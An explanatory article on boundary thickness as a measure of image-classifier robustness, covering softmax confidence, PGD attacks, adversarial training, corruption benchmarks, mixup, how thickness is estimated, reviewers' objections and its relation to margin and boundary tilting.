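# Boundary thickness as a measure of classifier robustness

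## Decision boundaries and the two kinds of robustness at issue

Boundary thickness measures how gradually a classifier passes from one answer to another as its input changes. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* and argued that classifiers with thicker boundaries are more robust to both adversarial changes and corruptions. Adversarial changes are tiny changes computed to make the classifier err, while corruptions are unintended degradations of an image, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. Most of the evidence on thickness comes from image classifiers, above all those tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. These are small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, frog and truck.

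### From scores to a boundary

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the whole image amounts to 3,072 numbers. It is convenient to think of it as a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the input space. The classifier, here a neural network, turns that point into ten scores, one for each class. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

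p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_K))

where z_k is the score of class k and K is the number of classes. Suppose there are only three classes, and the scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities come out at 67%, 24% and 9%. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence in that prediction is 67%.

Confidence of this kind need not match how often the network is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of an older design with a modern one of 110 layers. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. The paper attributes this overconfidence partly to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, which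 penalises a low probability on the correct class. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities on the correct classes closer to 100%.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two leading classes are tied. For example, the network might predict "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other. In a 3,072-dimensional input space, the boundary is a surface, and a neural network's boundary can bend in complicated ways. Its position determines where the prediction changes, but not how fast the probabilities change across it.

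A simple operation separates the two. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, examine what happens when one multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. The order of the scores stays as it was, so every prediction stays as it was, and so does every tie. The probabilities do change. If one triples the scores in the example above to 6, 3 and 0, the network still predicts "cat", now with 95% confidence. A very large multiplier puts practically all the probability on the leading class, and a multiplier near zero spreads it evenly over all of them. (Practitioners usually speak of the temperature, the number by which they divide the scores, so a high temperature means low confidence.)

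The same thing happens with a single input number x and two classes, A and B. Suppose one classifier gives class A the probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and another gives it 1/(1 + e^(−10x)). Both probabilities are 50% at x = 0 and higher for every positive x, so the classifiers share a boundary. But the first reaches 90% confidence at x = 2.2, and the second at x = 0.22.

### Adversarial examples and how attacks find them

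An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way of making them that takes little computation, and proposed an explanation of why they exist. If a score depends on thousands of input numbers, an attacker can change each one slightly in whichever direction does harm, and the small effects add up to a large one. Their attack does this in one step. On a CIFAR-10 network, it produced an error rate of 87%, with high confidence in the wrong answers.

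The size of a perturbation depends on how it is measured. Its ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the image. Its ℓ2 size is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, common limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and they allow very different perturbations. Shifting all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but produces an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. If only one number changes, by 0.5, the perturbation meets the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

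The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard choice for both attack and defence. In its ℓ∞ form, with a limit of ε, it runs as follows:

1. Add a small random perturbation to the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction of change that raises the loss.
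3. Move every number a fixed small step in that direction.
4. Wherever a number now lies more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. Then return to step 2.

Step 4 is called the "projection". In the ℓ2 form, the attacker instead shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is at most ε. A typical setting for CIFAR-10 is ten steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. "PGD-20" means the same procedure with twenty steps.

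PGD may not find the worst perturbation within the limit. Mądry and colleagues checked how much it might miss by restarting it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that other attacks using the same gradient information would not do much better. This is not proof, and many published defences seemed robust until somebody tried a stronger attack.

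### Robust accuracy, adversarial training and the gap

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack of a given size. It is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images. With the same perturbation limit for every attack, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate, because a better attack may lower it.

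For this reason, public comparisons now rely on AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the 98 CIFAR-10 models that the RobustBench leaderboard lists for an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, but only 75.28% of attacked images. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on clean images, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on clean images.

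Those models owe their robustness to adversarial training. In ordinary training one adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss on the training images. In adversarial training one adjusts them to lower the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause near each image:

minimise over the weights: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct class, δ a perturbation within the limit and L the loss. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the attacked images instead of the originals. The attack has to run again for each batch because the previous update changed the weights.

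Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as separating small boxes around the data points, rather than only the points themselves. A simple boundary that separates the points may cut through these boxes. The boundary then needs a more complicated shape, which requires a larger network. When they trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image.

A network that withstands attacks on its training images may not withstand them on new ones. The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. Suppose a network under PGD attack still correctly classifies 45,000 of the 50,000 training images and 5,000 of the 10,000 test images. Its robust accuracy is 90% on the training data and 50% on the test data, so the gap is 40 percentage points. Another network with robust accuracies of 58% and 52% has a gap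 of only 6 points and is slightly more robust on new images. But a network that misclassifies every attacked image has a gap of zero. A small gap therefore does not show that a network is robust, and a quantity that predicts the gap well may not predict robust accuracy.

A network's accuracy under attack is often much lower on test images than on training images. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and found gaps from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some of the networks withstood PGD attacks on every training image, but the best of these withstood them on only 65% of test images.

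The gap also grows during training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked one network as it trained. Its robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Meanwhile, error on clean test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so anyone tracking only clean accuracy would have thought the extra training helped. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and found that stopping training early reduced it as much as most of the more elaborate remedies did.

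### Corrupted images

No attacker stands behind a foggy photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built test sets for damage of this ordinary sort, including one for CIFAR-10 that goes by the name CIFAR-10-C. It applies 15 types of corruption to the test images:

| Category | Types of corruption |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise (from the graininess of light itself), impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) |
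| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes in five degrees of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. Researchers usually report average accuracy over some or all of them, and the choice matters. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), for instance, uses only the highest severity. The average can also hide differences between types of corruption. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) reports separate scores on all 75 versions for a catalogue of small network designs, and the designs that did best on one type were mostly not the best on another.

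Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness from adversarial robustness as average-case versus worst-case performance. Corruption tests apply the same corruptions to every classifier and measure its average performance, while adversarial tests look for any perturbation within a set limit that fools a particular classifier. A method can improve one kind of robustness without much improving the other. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and found an error rate of 89.4% without any special training. Training on images with random noise of the same size as the attack reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, because random changes mostly cancel out, whereas adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made predictions a good deal more stable under everyday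 changes to an image.

Yang and colleagues call corruptions "out-of-distribution transforms", and much of the thickness literature simply says "out-of-distribution". That term covers far more than CIFAR-10-C does. Each CIFAR-10-C image is a corrupted version of an ordinary test photograph and still belongs to one of the ten classes, such as a frog in fog. Out-of-distribution data can also include images that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of a teapot. Hendrycks and Dietterich treat such "unknown unknowns" as a separate problem, and results on CIFAR-10-C don't show how a classifier handles them. Those results may not even carry over to larger corrupted images. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that results on 32-by-32 images did not predict robustness to corruption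 on larger ones.

### Mixup

One training method comes up repeatedly in work on thickness, because it acts directly on what happens between classes. Under the name mixup, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed to train networks on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion:

x = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂

y = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

If we blend a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck using λ = 0.7, a pixel with a red value of 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the truck picture gets the value 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The cat picture's label is a list with a 1 for "cat" and a 0 for each of the other nine classes, and the truck picture's label has its 1 at "truck", so the blended label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. We then train the network to predict 70% cat and 30% truck for the blended picture.

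For each pair, the method picks λ at random between 0 and 1. The distribution has one parameter, which controls how often the blends are close to even. Zhang and colleagues made every value of λ equally likely in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Test error on clean images fell from 5.6% to 4.2% for one standard network.

Ordinary training does not constrain a network's output halfway between an image of a cat and an image of a truck, so its confidence may jump there from one class to the other. Mixup trains the network to shift its confidence in proportion to how far the input has moved from one image toward the other. When Zhang and colleagues examined trained networks at points between training images, the mixup network predicted a class that belonged to neither image less often than the ordinarily trained network, and its output changed less steeply with the input.

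### What to measure

Researchers can measure a network's robustness by attacking it, or running it on CIFAR-10-C, and counting the errors. The count does not explain why one network is more robust than another, and it depends on the choice of attack or corruption. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of the trained network itself that correlate with robustness, partly to understand it and partly to give training a target. Kim and colleagues sort the candidate properties into five families: weight size, margins, output smoothness, flatness of the loss around the trained weights, and gradient size.

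Margin, the distance from the data to the decision boundary, is the obvious geometric candidate for measuring robustness. Yang and colleagues thought it incomplete, and their paper begins its case with a drawing of two toy classifiers that have the same margin. In one, the confidence levels on either side of the boundary lie close together, so the boundary fits easily into the narrow space between the two classes. In the other, they lie far apart, which makes the training data harder to fit but, Yang and colleagues argue, makes the classifier harder to attack. A drawing can't show whether this holds for networks with millions of weights, but it raises the question of which measurable property of a trained network indicates its robustness, if distance to the boundary is not enough.

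## How boundary thickness is defined and estimated

Boundary thickness is a length. Draw a straight line from one input to another that the network assigns to a different class, and measure the part of the line on which the probabilities of the two classes are close. The thickness is the average of that length over many such lines. Yang and colleagues define it as

Θ(f, α, β, p) = E over (x_r, x_s) drawn from p of [ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ I{α < g_ij(x(t)) < β} dt ]

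### The parts of the formula

Here f is the network's softmax output, the list of class probabilities, and x_r and x_s are two points in input space. The rule for picking these pairs is p. The definition leaves this rule open, and the points need not be training images. The classes i and j are the network's predictions at x_r and x_s, so the formula doesn't use the correct labels.

The segment between the two points is x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s, which runs from x_s at t = 0 to x_r at t = 1. The points in between are blends of the two inputs, as in mixup, but here we only compute the network's output on them.

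At each point of the segment, the confidence gap is the probability of class i minus the probability of class j:

g_ij(x) = f(x)_i − f(x)_j

If the network gives 90% to "cat" and 6% to "dog", the gap between cat and dog is 0.84. The gap is at least zero at x_r, because i is the leading class there, and at most zero at x_s. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so the gap must be zero somewhere between x_r and x_s.

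The numbers α and β, both between −1 and 1, set the range of gaps that counts as "close". The indicator I{…} equals 1 where the gap lies strictly between α and β, and 0 elsewhere, so its integral over t is the fraction of the segment that lies in the range. Multiplying by ‖x_r − x_s‖, the ℓ2 length of the segment, turns this fraction into a distance. E is the expectation, or average, over pairs drawn from p.

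Yang and colleagues usually set α = 0 and β = 0.75. With only two classes, a gap of 0 means probabilities of 50% and 50%, and a gap of 0.75 means 87.5% and 12.5%. The measured part of the segment therefore starts at the decision boundary and extends towards x_r until the network is 87.5% confident. Points on the x_s side of the boundary don't count because the gap there is negative. Yang and colleagues argue that measuring one side is enough because, by symmetry, a range from −0.75 to 0.75 would on average give twice the length.

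The one-input classifier 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 50% at x = 0 to 87.5% at x = 1.95, so its thickness is 1.95 on any segment that covers this range. A version ten times as steep has a thickness of 0.19.

The formula's result does not depend on where the boundary lies on the segment. If the gap falls from 0.75 to 0 between distances 0.1 and 0.3 from the image, the segment contributes 0.2. It would contribute the same amount if the gap fell between 0.7 and 0.9, although an attacker moving along the segment would then have to go three times as far to change the prediction. With β = 1, the result would depend on this distance, because the gap never quite reaches 1 and every point between the image and the boundary would count. If x_s were also the nearest boundary point, the counted length would equal the distance used in the margin.

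With more than two classes, a point can add to the thickness even where the network is confident in its prediction, because the gap compares only classes i and j. For example, halfway between an image of a cat and an image of a dog, a network might give 96% to "frog", 3% to "cat" and 1% to "dog". The gap between cat and dog is then 0.02, which is inside the range. Zhang and colleagues found such third-class predictions when they checked points between training images.

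### Estimating thickness for a trained network

It is impossible to average over every pair of points, or to evaluate a network at every point of a segment, so in practice one samples. For networks that have not gone through adversarial training, Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Pick a training image x_r at random and note the class i that the network predicts for it.
2. Pick a different class j at random and run an ℓ2 PGD attack that pushes the image towards class j. The attack takes 20 steps of length 0.2 and must stay within a distance of 1.0 from x_r. Its result is x_s.
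3. Run the network on 128 evenly spaced points along the segment from x_r to x_s, and compute the confidence gap at each.
4. Add up the length of the parts of the segment where the gap lies between 0 and 0.75.
5. Do the same for 320 images and take the average.

The attack in step 2 is targeted, meaning that it lowers the loss on one chosen class instead of raising the loss on the correct class. Its twenty steps of 0.2 add up to 4.0, four times the allowed distance, so it can reach the limit in five steps and use the other fifteen to improve its direction.

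Let us work through one segment. Suppose the attack turns a cat into a "dog" and ends exactly 1.0 away from the original image. Starting from the image, the gap is above 0.75 at the first 60 of the 128 points. At the next 30 it lies between 0.75 and 0, and at the last 38 it is negative, which means that "dog" is ahead of "cat". The thickness on this segment is

1.0 × 30/128 ≈ 0.23

If two more images gave 0.10 and 0.42, the estimate from all three would be 0.25. Each of the 128 points represents less than 0.01 of length, so the spacing of the points adds little error to an estimate of this size.

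The full estimate takes 320 × 128 = 40,960 runs of the network, fewer than the 50,000 in one pass through the training images, plus 6,400 gradient computations for the attacks. Yang and colleagues call thickness easy to measure compared with the exact margin, which requires finding the nearest point on the boundary. No practical method finds that point for a general neural network. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS was not convinced that thickness is any more "straightforward", since it too depends on running attacks. The reviewer has a point, because when Yang and colleagues needed margins for their own comparison, they approximated them along the direction of an attack, which takes no more computation than estimating thickness.

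Kim and colleagues used a variant of this procedure in their study of 1,344 networks. They computed thickness over the whole training set instead of 320 images, used ten attack steps instead of twenty, and averaged only over images whose predicted class the attack changed.

### Why the segment follows an attack

One can also choose the pairs with less computation by taking two random training images with different labels instead of running an attack. Yang and colleagues tried this and got much larger thickness values for every network they measured.

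They explain the larger values by the angle at which the segment crosses the boundary. If the region where the gap lies between α and β is a flat band of width w, a segment that crosses it at an angle θ from the perpendicular spends a length of w/cos θ inside it. That length is twice the width of the band at 60 degrees and nearly six times the width at 80 degrees. The line from a random cat image to a random truck image need not be perpendicular to the boundary. An attack follows the gradient, which for a linear classifier is exactly perpendicular to the boundary. A neural network's boundary bends, so the attack is at best approximately perpendicular to it.

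The slant is probably only part of the explanation. Two photographs usually lie much further apart than a photograph and its adversarial example, so the segment between them has more room to span the full width of a wide band. A longer segment is also more likely to pass through regions where a third class leads and the gap between i and j is close to zero. The comparison doesn't separate these causes, but it does show that thickness measured on random pairs and thickness measured along attacks are on different scales and shouldn't be compared directly.

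Yang and colleagues have a further reason for preferring attacks, which is that a function that oscillates can be clearly less robust than one that doesn't and still have the same thickness on the whole segment. Suppose the gap falls in a straight line from 1 to −1 over a segment of length 1. It crosses the range from 0.75 to 0 in a length of 0.375 and reaches the boundary at the halfway point. Now suppose the gap instead falls from 1 to −1, climbs back to 1 and falls to −1 again, each time over a third of the segment. It crosses the range three times, three times as fast, so each pass takes a length of 0.125 and the total is again 0.375. But the first boundary is now at a distance of 1/6 rather than 1/2, so a perturbation a third as large is enough to change the prediction.

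An attack that starts at the image would tend to stop a third of the way along, at the first valley, where the probability of the target class peaks. Measured on this shorter segment, the thickness is 0.125, so the two functions now have different thicknesses. This remedy relies on the attack stopping there. PGD moves in steps of fixed length and can jump over a valley narrower than a step.

The remedy also makes thickness depend on PGD. If a network's gradients lead PGD in an unhelpful direction, x_s will be a poor choice, and the thickness measured towards it will describe the boundary poorly. Kim and colleagues also use PGD to measure robust accuracy, partly for consistency with how they compute thickness. That is sensible, but errors in PGD may then affect both thickness and the robust accuracy it is supposed to predict.

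Two of the reviewers wanted more on the choice of x_s. One suspected that the adversarial direction is not the best for measuring thickness, and wrote after the reviewers' discussion that picking adversarial examples introduces a strong bias and limits the scope of the results. The published paper partly answers this by reporting that the training methods rank in the same order whether thickness is measured with random pairs or with attacks. Mixup gives the thickest boundaries, followed by ordinary training with weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small) and then ordinary training without it.

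### Attack size and the scale of the pixels

A segment can't add more than its own length to the measured thickness. If the attack must stay within a distance of 1.0, and we measure the segment on the same scale, the thickness can't exceed 1.0 however wide the band is. The reviewer who questioned the attack direction also asked about this upper bound. Because of this limit, the measured thickness shrinks when the attack becomes too small, as Yang and colleagues expected and found in their tests.

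Limiting the segment's length is a particular problem when comparing robust networks, because a short segment is most likely to miss part or all of the band in these networks. Suppose an image has a gap of 0.99 between its predicted class and the target class, and the attack only reduces it to 0.80. No point on the segment has a gap below 0.75, so the segment contributes zero, even though the network withstood the attack. Definition 1 taken literally gives zero for every failed attack, because i and j are then the same class and the gap between a class and itself is 0 everywhere. Kim and colleagues avoid these zeros by excluding such images, but the average then covers only images on which the attack succeeded, which may be a small and unusual group for a robust network.

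For adversarially trained networks, Yang and colleagues doubled the attack size to 2.0 and kept 20 steps of size 0.2. A larger attack reaches the boundary more often, but it also raises the maximum possible thickness from 1.0 to 2.0, so the values for these networks are not directly comparable with those for the others.

Thickness also depends on how pixel values are scaled. Researchers usually normalize an image before it enters a network, by subtracting an average from each colour value and dividing by a standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the standard deviations are 0.2023 for red, 0.1994 for green and 0.2010 for blue. Dividing by roughly 0.2 multiplies every distance by about 5. Yang and colleagues measure thickness on normalized images, so the 0.23 in the example above would be about 0.05 on the original scale.

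The size of an attack is easy to misjudge because it depends on whether it is measured on normalized images or on the original pixel values. An attack of size 1.0 on normalized images moves an image by only about 0.2 on the original scale, where a common ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. If the limit of 1.0 is instead applied to the original pixel values, the resulting segment can be about 5 long when measured on normalized images, which raises the maximum possible thickness. Two research groups could therefore both report an attack size of 1.0 and get quite different thicknesses for the same network.

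### Do other settings change the ranking?

What matters most for the uses of thickness is whether networks keep their order when the settings change, rather than whether the values stay the same. The *Supplementary Materials of “Boundary Thickness and Robustness in Learning Models”* repeat the main comparisons with other values of β and other attack sizes:

| Networks and segments | Usual setting | Alternatives | Result |
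|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training and mixup, segments along attacks | β = 0.75 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Same order of training methods |
| Ordinary training and mixup, random pairs | β = 0.75 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Same order of training methods |
| Ordinary training and mixup, segments along attacks | Attack size 1.0 | 2.0, 0.6 | Same order of training methods |
| Adversarial training, segments along attacks | β = 0.75, attack size 2.0 | β = 0.5; attack size 1.0; attack size 0.6 | Robustness still increases with thickness |

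For the adversarially trained networks, the step length shrank along with the attack, to 0.1 and 0.06. Thickness falls as β approaches α, because a narrower range of gaps can't take up more of a segment than a wider range that contains it.

All of these tests vary the upper end of the range, β, but keep the lower end, α, at 0, so they don't show what would happen if the range began at a gap of, say, 0.3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best α and β might differ from network to network and that one would ideally tune them on a small validation set. They think the tests make an exact search unnecessary, and that the main thing is to avoid combining α = 0 with β = 1, which turns thickness into a kind of margin.

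The most critical of Yang and colleagues' four reviewers found the definition "rather complex" and asked how to choose α, β and p. The reviewer pointed out that classifier A might have a thicker boundary than classifier B under one set of parameters and a thinner one under another.

It is easy to construct such a case. Suppose that, on a typical segment, the two classifiers' gaps fall over these distances:

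| | From 0.75 to 0.5 | From 0.5 to 0 | Thickness with β = 0.5 | Thickness with β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Classifier B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A has the thicker boundary when β = 0.5, but B does when β = 0.75. The definition allows this because β sets how much of the region further from the tie is included. A's probabilities change slowly near the tie and quickly further out, while B's change more evenly.

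In all the settings Yang and colleagues tested, thicker boundaries went together with greater robustness. That is decent evidence for the comparisons they made, but they chose training methods that differ a lot in how strongly they regularize the network, or keep it from fitting the training data too closely. If two networks were trained in nearly the same way, their ranking by thickness could well reverse when β changes, and the tests were not designed to check this. Anyone who uses thickness to choose between two similar networks should compute it at several values of β to see whether the ranking holds.

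A reviewer also thought 320 images were rather few, asked how far the estimate might be from the true value, and wanted the number of images stated in the main text rather than only in the supplement. The published main text does state it. Yang and colleagues replied that using 1,280 images instead of 320 reduced the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.037 to 0.020. This is roughly the expected reduction, since four times as many independent samples should halve the random error. If 0.037 is typical, two networks measured on 320 images each need to differ by roughly 0.1 before we can be confident that the difference is more than chance.

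This objection is the easiest to meet because more images are easy to add, and Kim and colleagues met it by using the whole training set. But the standard deviation only reflects which images were sampled. It would be just as small if every segment were too short to reach the far side of the band, or if the attack moved in a poor direction each time, so the reviewer's question about the distance from the true value remains partly open. That true value also depends on α, β, the rule for choosing pairs and the scale of the images, and is undefined until these are fixed.

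The reviewer who had asked about the sample size eventually agreed that the measure has several "knobs to tune" and thought the paper had studied them well. The conference accepted the paper. Its committee asked Yang and colleagues to add the points from their reply to the reviewers and, in particular, to clarify how thickness differs from margin.

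## What has been proved about thickness, margin, tilting and mixup

Yang and colleagues support their definition with four short proofs, about linear classifiers, margin, tilted boundaries and mixup. The proofs show what affects the measure and where it differs from margin, but none establishes that a thicker boundary makes a neural network more robust.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier for two classes computes a single score, u = w·x + b, from the input x, a list of weights w and a constant b. The first class gets the probability σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and the second class gets the rest, so the confidence gap is

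g = σ(u) − (1 − σ(u)) = 2σ(u) − 1

Solving for the score gives

u = ln((1 + g)/(1 − g))

A gap of 0 therefore corresponds to a score of 0, and a gap of 0.75 to a score of ln(1.75/0.25) = ln 7, or about 1.95.

To get from scores to distances, suppose we move straight at the boundary, which for a linear classifier is also the direction of an ℓ2 attack. Each unit of distance then changes the score by ‖w‖, the ordinary length of the list of weights. The score needs a distance of ln 7/‖w‖ to go from 0 to ln 7, and this is the thickness for the usual range. For any α and β, the formula is

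Θ = [ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − ln((1 + α)/(1 − α))] / ‖w‖

For example, if the weights are 3 and 4, ‖w‖ is 5 and the usual thickness is 0.39. The formula does not include the constant b, which shifts the boundary towards one class or the other.

The formula holds only if the segment is long enough to cross the whole band. Yang and colleagues' proof also covers shorter segments, for which only the part of the band that the segment reaches counts. A segment that starts at an image and runs straight across the boundary therefore contributes the smaller of ln 7/‖w‖ and the image's distance to the boundary. If the classifier is less than 87.5% confident about the image, the image lies inside the band, and the measured thickness is its distance to the boundary.

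A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that keeps the nearest training points as far from the boundary as possible. By convention, its weights are scaled so that the nearest points on the two sides, the support vectors, have scores of 1 and −1. The strip between them then has width 2/‖w‖, which is the usual SVM margin and twice the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. An SVM does not output probabilities, but if we put its scores through σ, the support vectors have gaps of 0.46 and −0.46. Setting β and α to these two values makes the thickness exactly 2/‖w‖.

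The match depends on the SVM's convention, which ties the size of the weights to the position of the data. With a linear classifier trained on its probabilities instead, as in logistic regression, the nearest training point might score 0.1 or 50. The band's width, ln 7/‖w‖, then describes how steeply confidence rises near the boundary and need not be related to the distance to the data.

### Margin as a limiting case

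The second result applies to any classifier with a softmax output, including a neural network. For an image x_r with predicted class i and another class j, let x_s be the nearest point to x_r where the classifier gives i and j equal probability. The margin of a dataset is the smallest distance from x_r to x_s over all images and all other classes. Yang and colleagues show that when α = 0 and β = 1, the thickness measured along a segment from x_r to x_s equals the segment's length.

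Since the gap never reaches 1, the proof only has to show that it stays above 0 until x_s. It does, because a zero any earlier would be a tie closer to the image. If we now take the smallest length over images and classes, we get the margin. (Strictly speaking this is a limiting case, since the definition of thickness requires β to be below 1.)

One of Yang and colleagues' reviewers objected to calling margin a special case of thickness, because margin takes a minimum over the data and thickness takes an average. A single image near the boundary can make these very different. If nine images lie 1.0 from the boundary and a tenth lies 0.01 from it, the minimum is 0.01 and the average is 0.90. The proposition is correct as stated because it explicitly takes the minimum, but this means it equates margin with a worst-case version of thickness, not the average in the definition. Choosing a p that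 always picks the image closest to the boundary would make the average equal the minimum, but nobody would measure thickness that way. Yang and colleagues replied that average margin is also in use, and that they compare thickness with both kinds of margin.

The comparison with average margin is the more interesting one, because there the only thing left to differ is β. Let us keep the nearest boundary point as x_s and lower β from 1 to 0.75. The distance from the image to the boundary then splits into two parts:

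distance = length where the gap is at least 0.75 + length where the gap is between 0 and 0.75

Average margin is the average of the whole distance. Thickness is the average of the low-confidence part alone, and leaves out the stretch around the image where the network is confident. Two networks can therefore swap places:

| | High-confidence part | Low-confidence part (thickness) | Distance to the boundary |
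|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

B has the thicker boundary, but an attacker has to go twice as far to fool A. For a given image, the distance to the nearest boundary point is by definition the size of the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction, so no other quantity can better predict robustness to ℓ2 perturbations on that image. If thickness predicts robustness better than margin does, the reason may be that the low-confidence part carries over better to new images or other kinds of attack, or that the distance was poorly estimated. The definitions alone can't show whether either explanation is right.

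When the segments end at the nearest boundary points, thickness is a lower bound on the images' average distance from the boundary, because the low-confidence part of a segment is never longer than the whole segment. If the thickness is small, the images may still be either close to the boundary or far from it.

The same reviewer found it strange that a change in β from 0.75 to 1 should make a big difference to the results. The linear formula suggests why it can. With α = 0, the width of the band is a constant divided by ‖w‖, and the constant grows without limit as β approaches 1:

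| β | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) | 1.10 | 1.95 | 2.94 | 5.29 | 7.60 |

With β = 1, the band has no upper limit, so the whole distance from the decision boundary to the image counts towards thickness. With β = 0.75, if the classifier gives an image a score of 10, only 1.95/10 of that distance, or about a fifth, counts. The other four fifths are included in the margin but not in the thickness.

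### Tilted boundaries

Photographs occupy a tiny part of input space, since almost any random setting of 3,072 pixel values looks like noise. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trace adversarial examples to this fact. If the data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, a boundary can tilt far towards a direction of little variation and still separate the classes. It then runs close to the data, so a small step in that direction crosses it. In one of their calculations, the data follow a normal distribution whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

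Yang and colleagues connect tilting with thickness for linear classifiers on data that a linear boundary can separate. They measure tilt against w*, the weights of the SVM, which are the shortest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (They leave out the constant b, so every boundary passes through the origin.) For a given length u, they consider all weights v of that length which also give every training point a score of at least 1, and look for the one that points furthest away from w*:

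T(u) = the minimum of |v·w*| / (‖v‖·‖w*‖), over all v with ‖v‖ = u and y_i v·x_i ≥ 1 for every i

Here x_i is a training point and y_i its class, written as 1 or −1. T(u) is the cosine of the largest possible tilt, so it is 1 when no tilt is possible and close to 0 when the boundary can tilt almost 90 degrees.

T(u) never increases as u grows. To prove this, let u₁ be greater than u₂, and let v be the most tilted weights of length u₂. Multiplying v by u₁/u₂ gives weights of length u₁ with the same direction and hence the same tilt. Every score grows, so all are still at least 1. The most tilted weights of length u₁ must therefore be at least as tilted as these. Since thickness is (ln 7)/u, a thicker boundary has a smaller or equal worst-case tilt.

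Two training points are enough to see this at work. Put one at (1, 0) in class 1 and the other at (−1, 0) in class −1. Both requirements come down to the first weight being at least 1, so the shortest admissible weights are w* = (1, 0). The cosine between v and w* is the first weight divided by u. It is smallest when the first weight is exactly 1 and the rest of the length goes into the second weight, which gives T(u) = 1/u:

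| Length of the weights, u | Thickness, ln 7/u | T(u) | Largest tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 1 | 0° |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 60° |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 84° |

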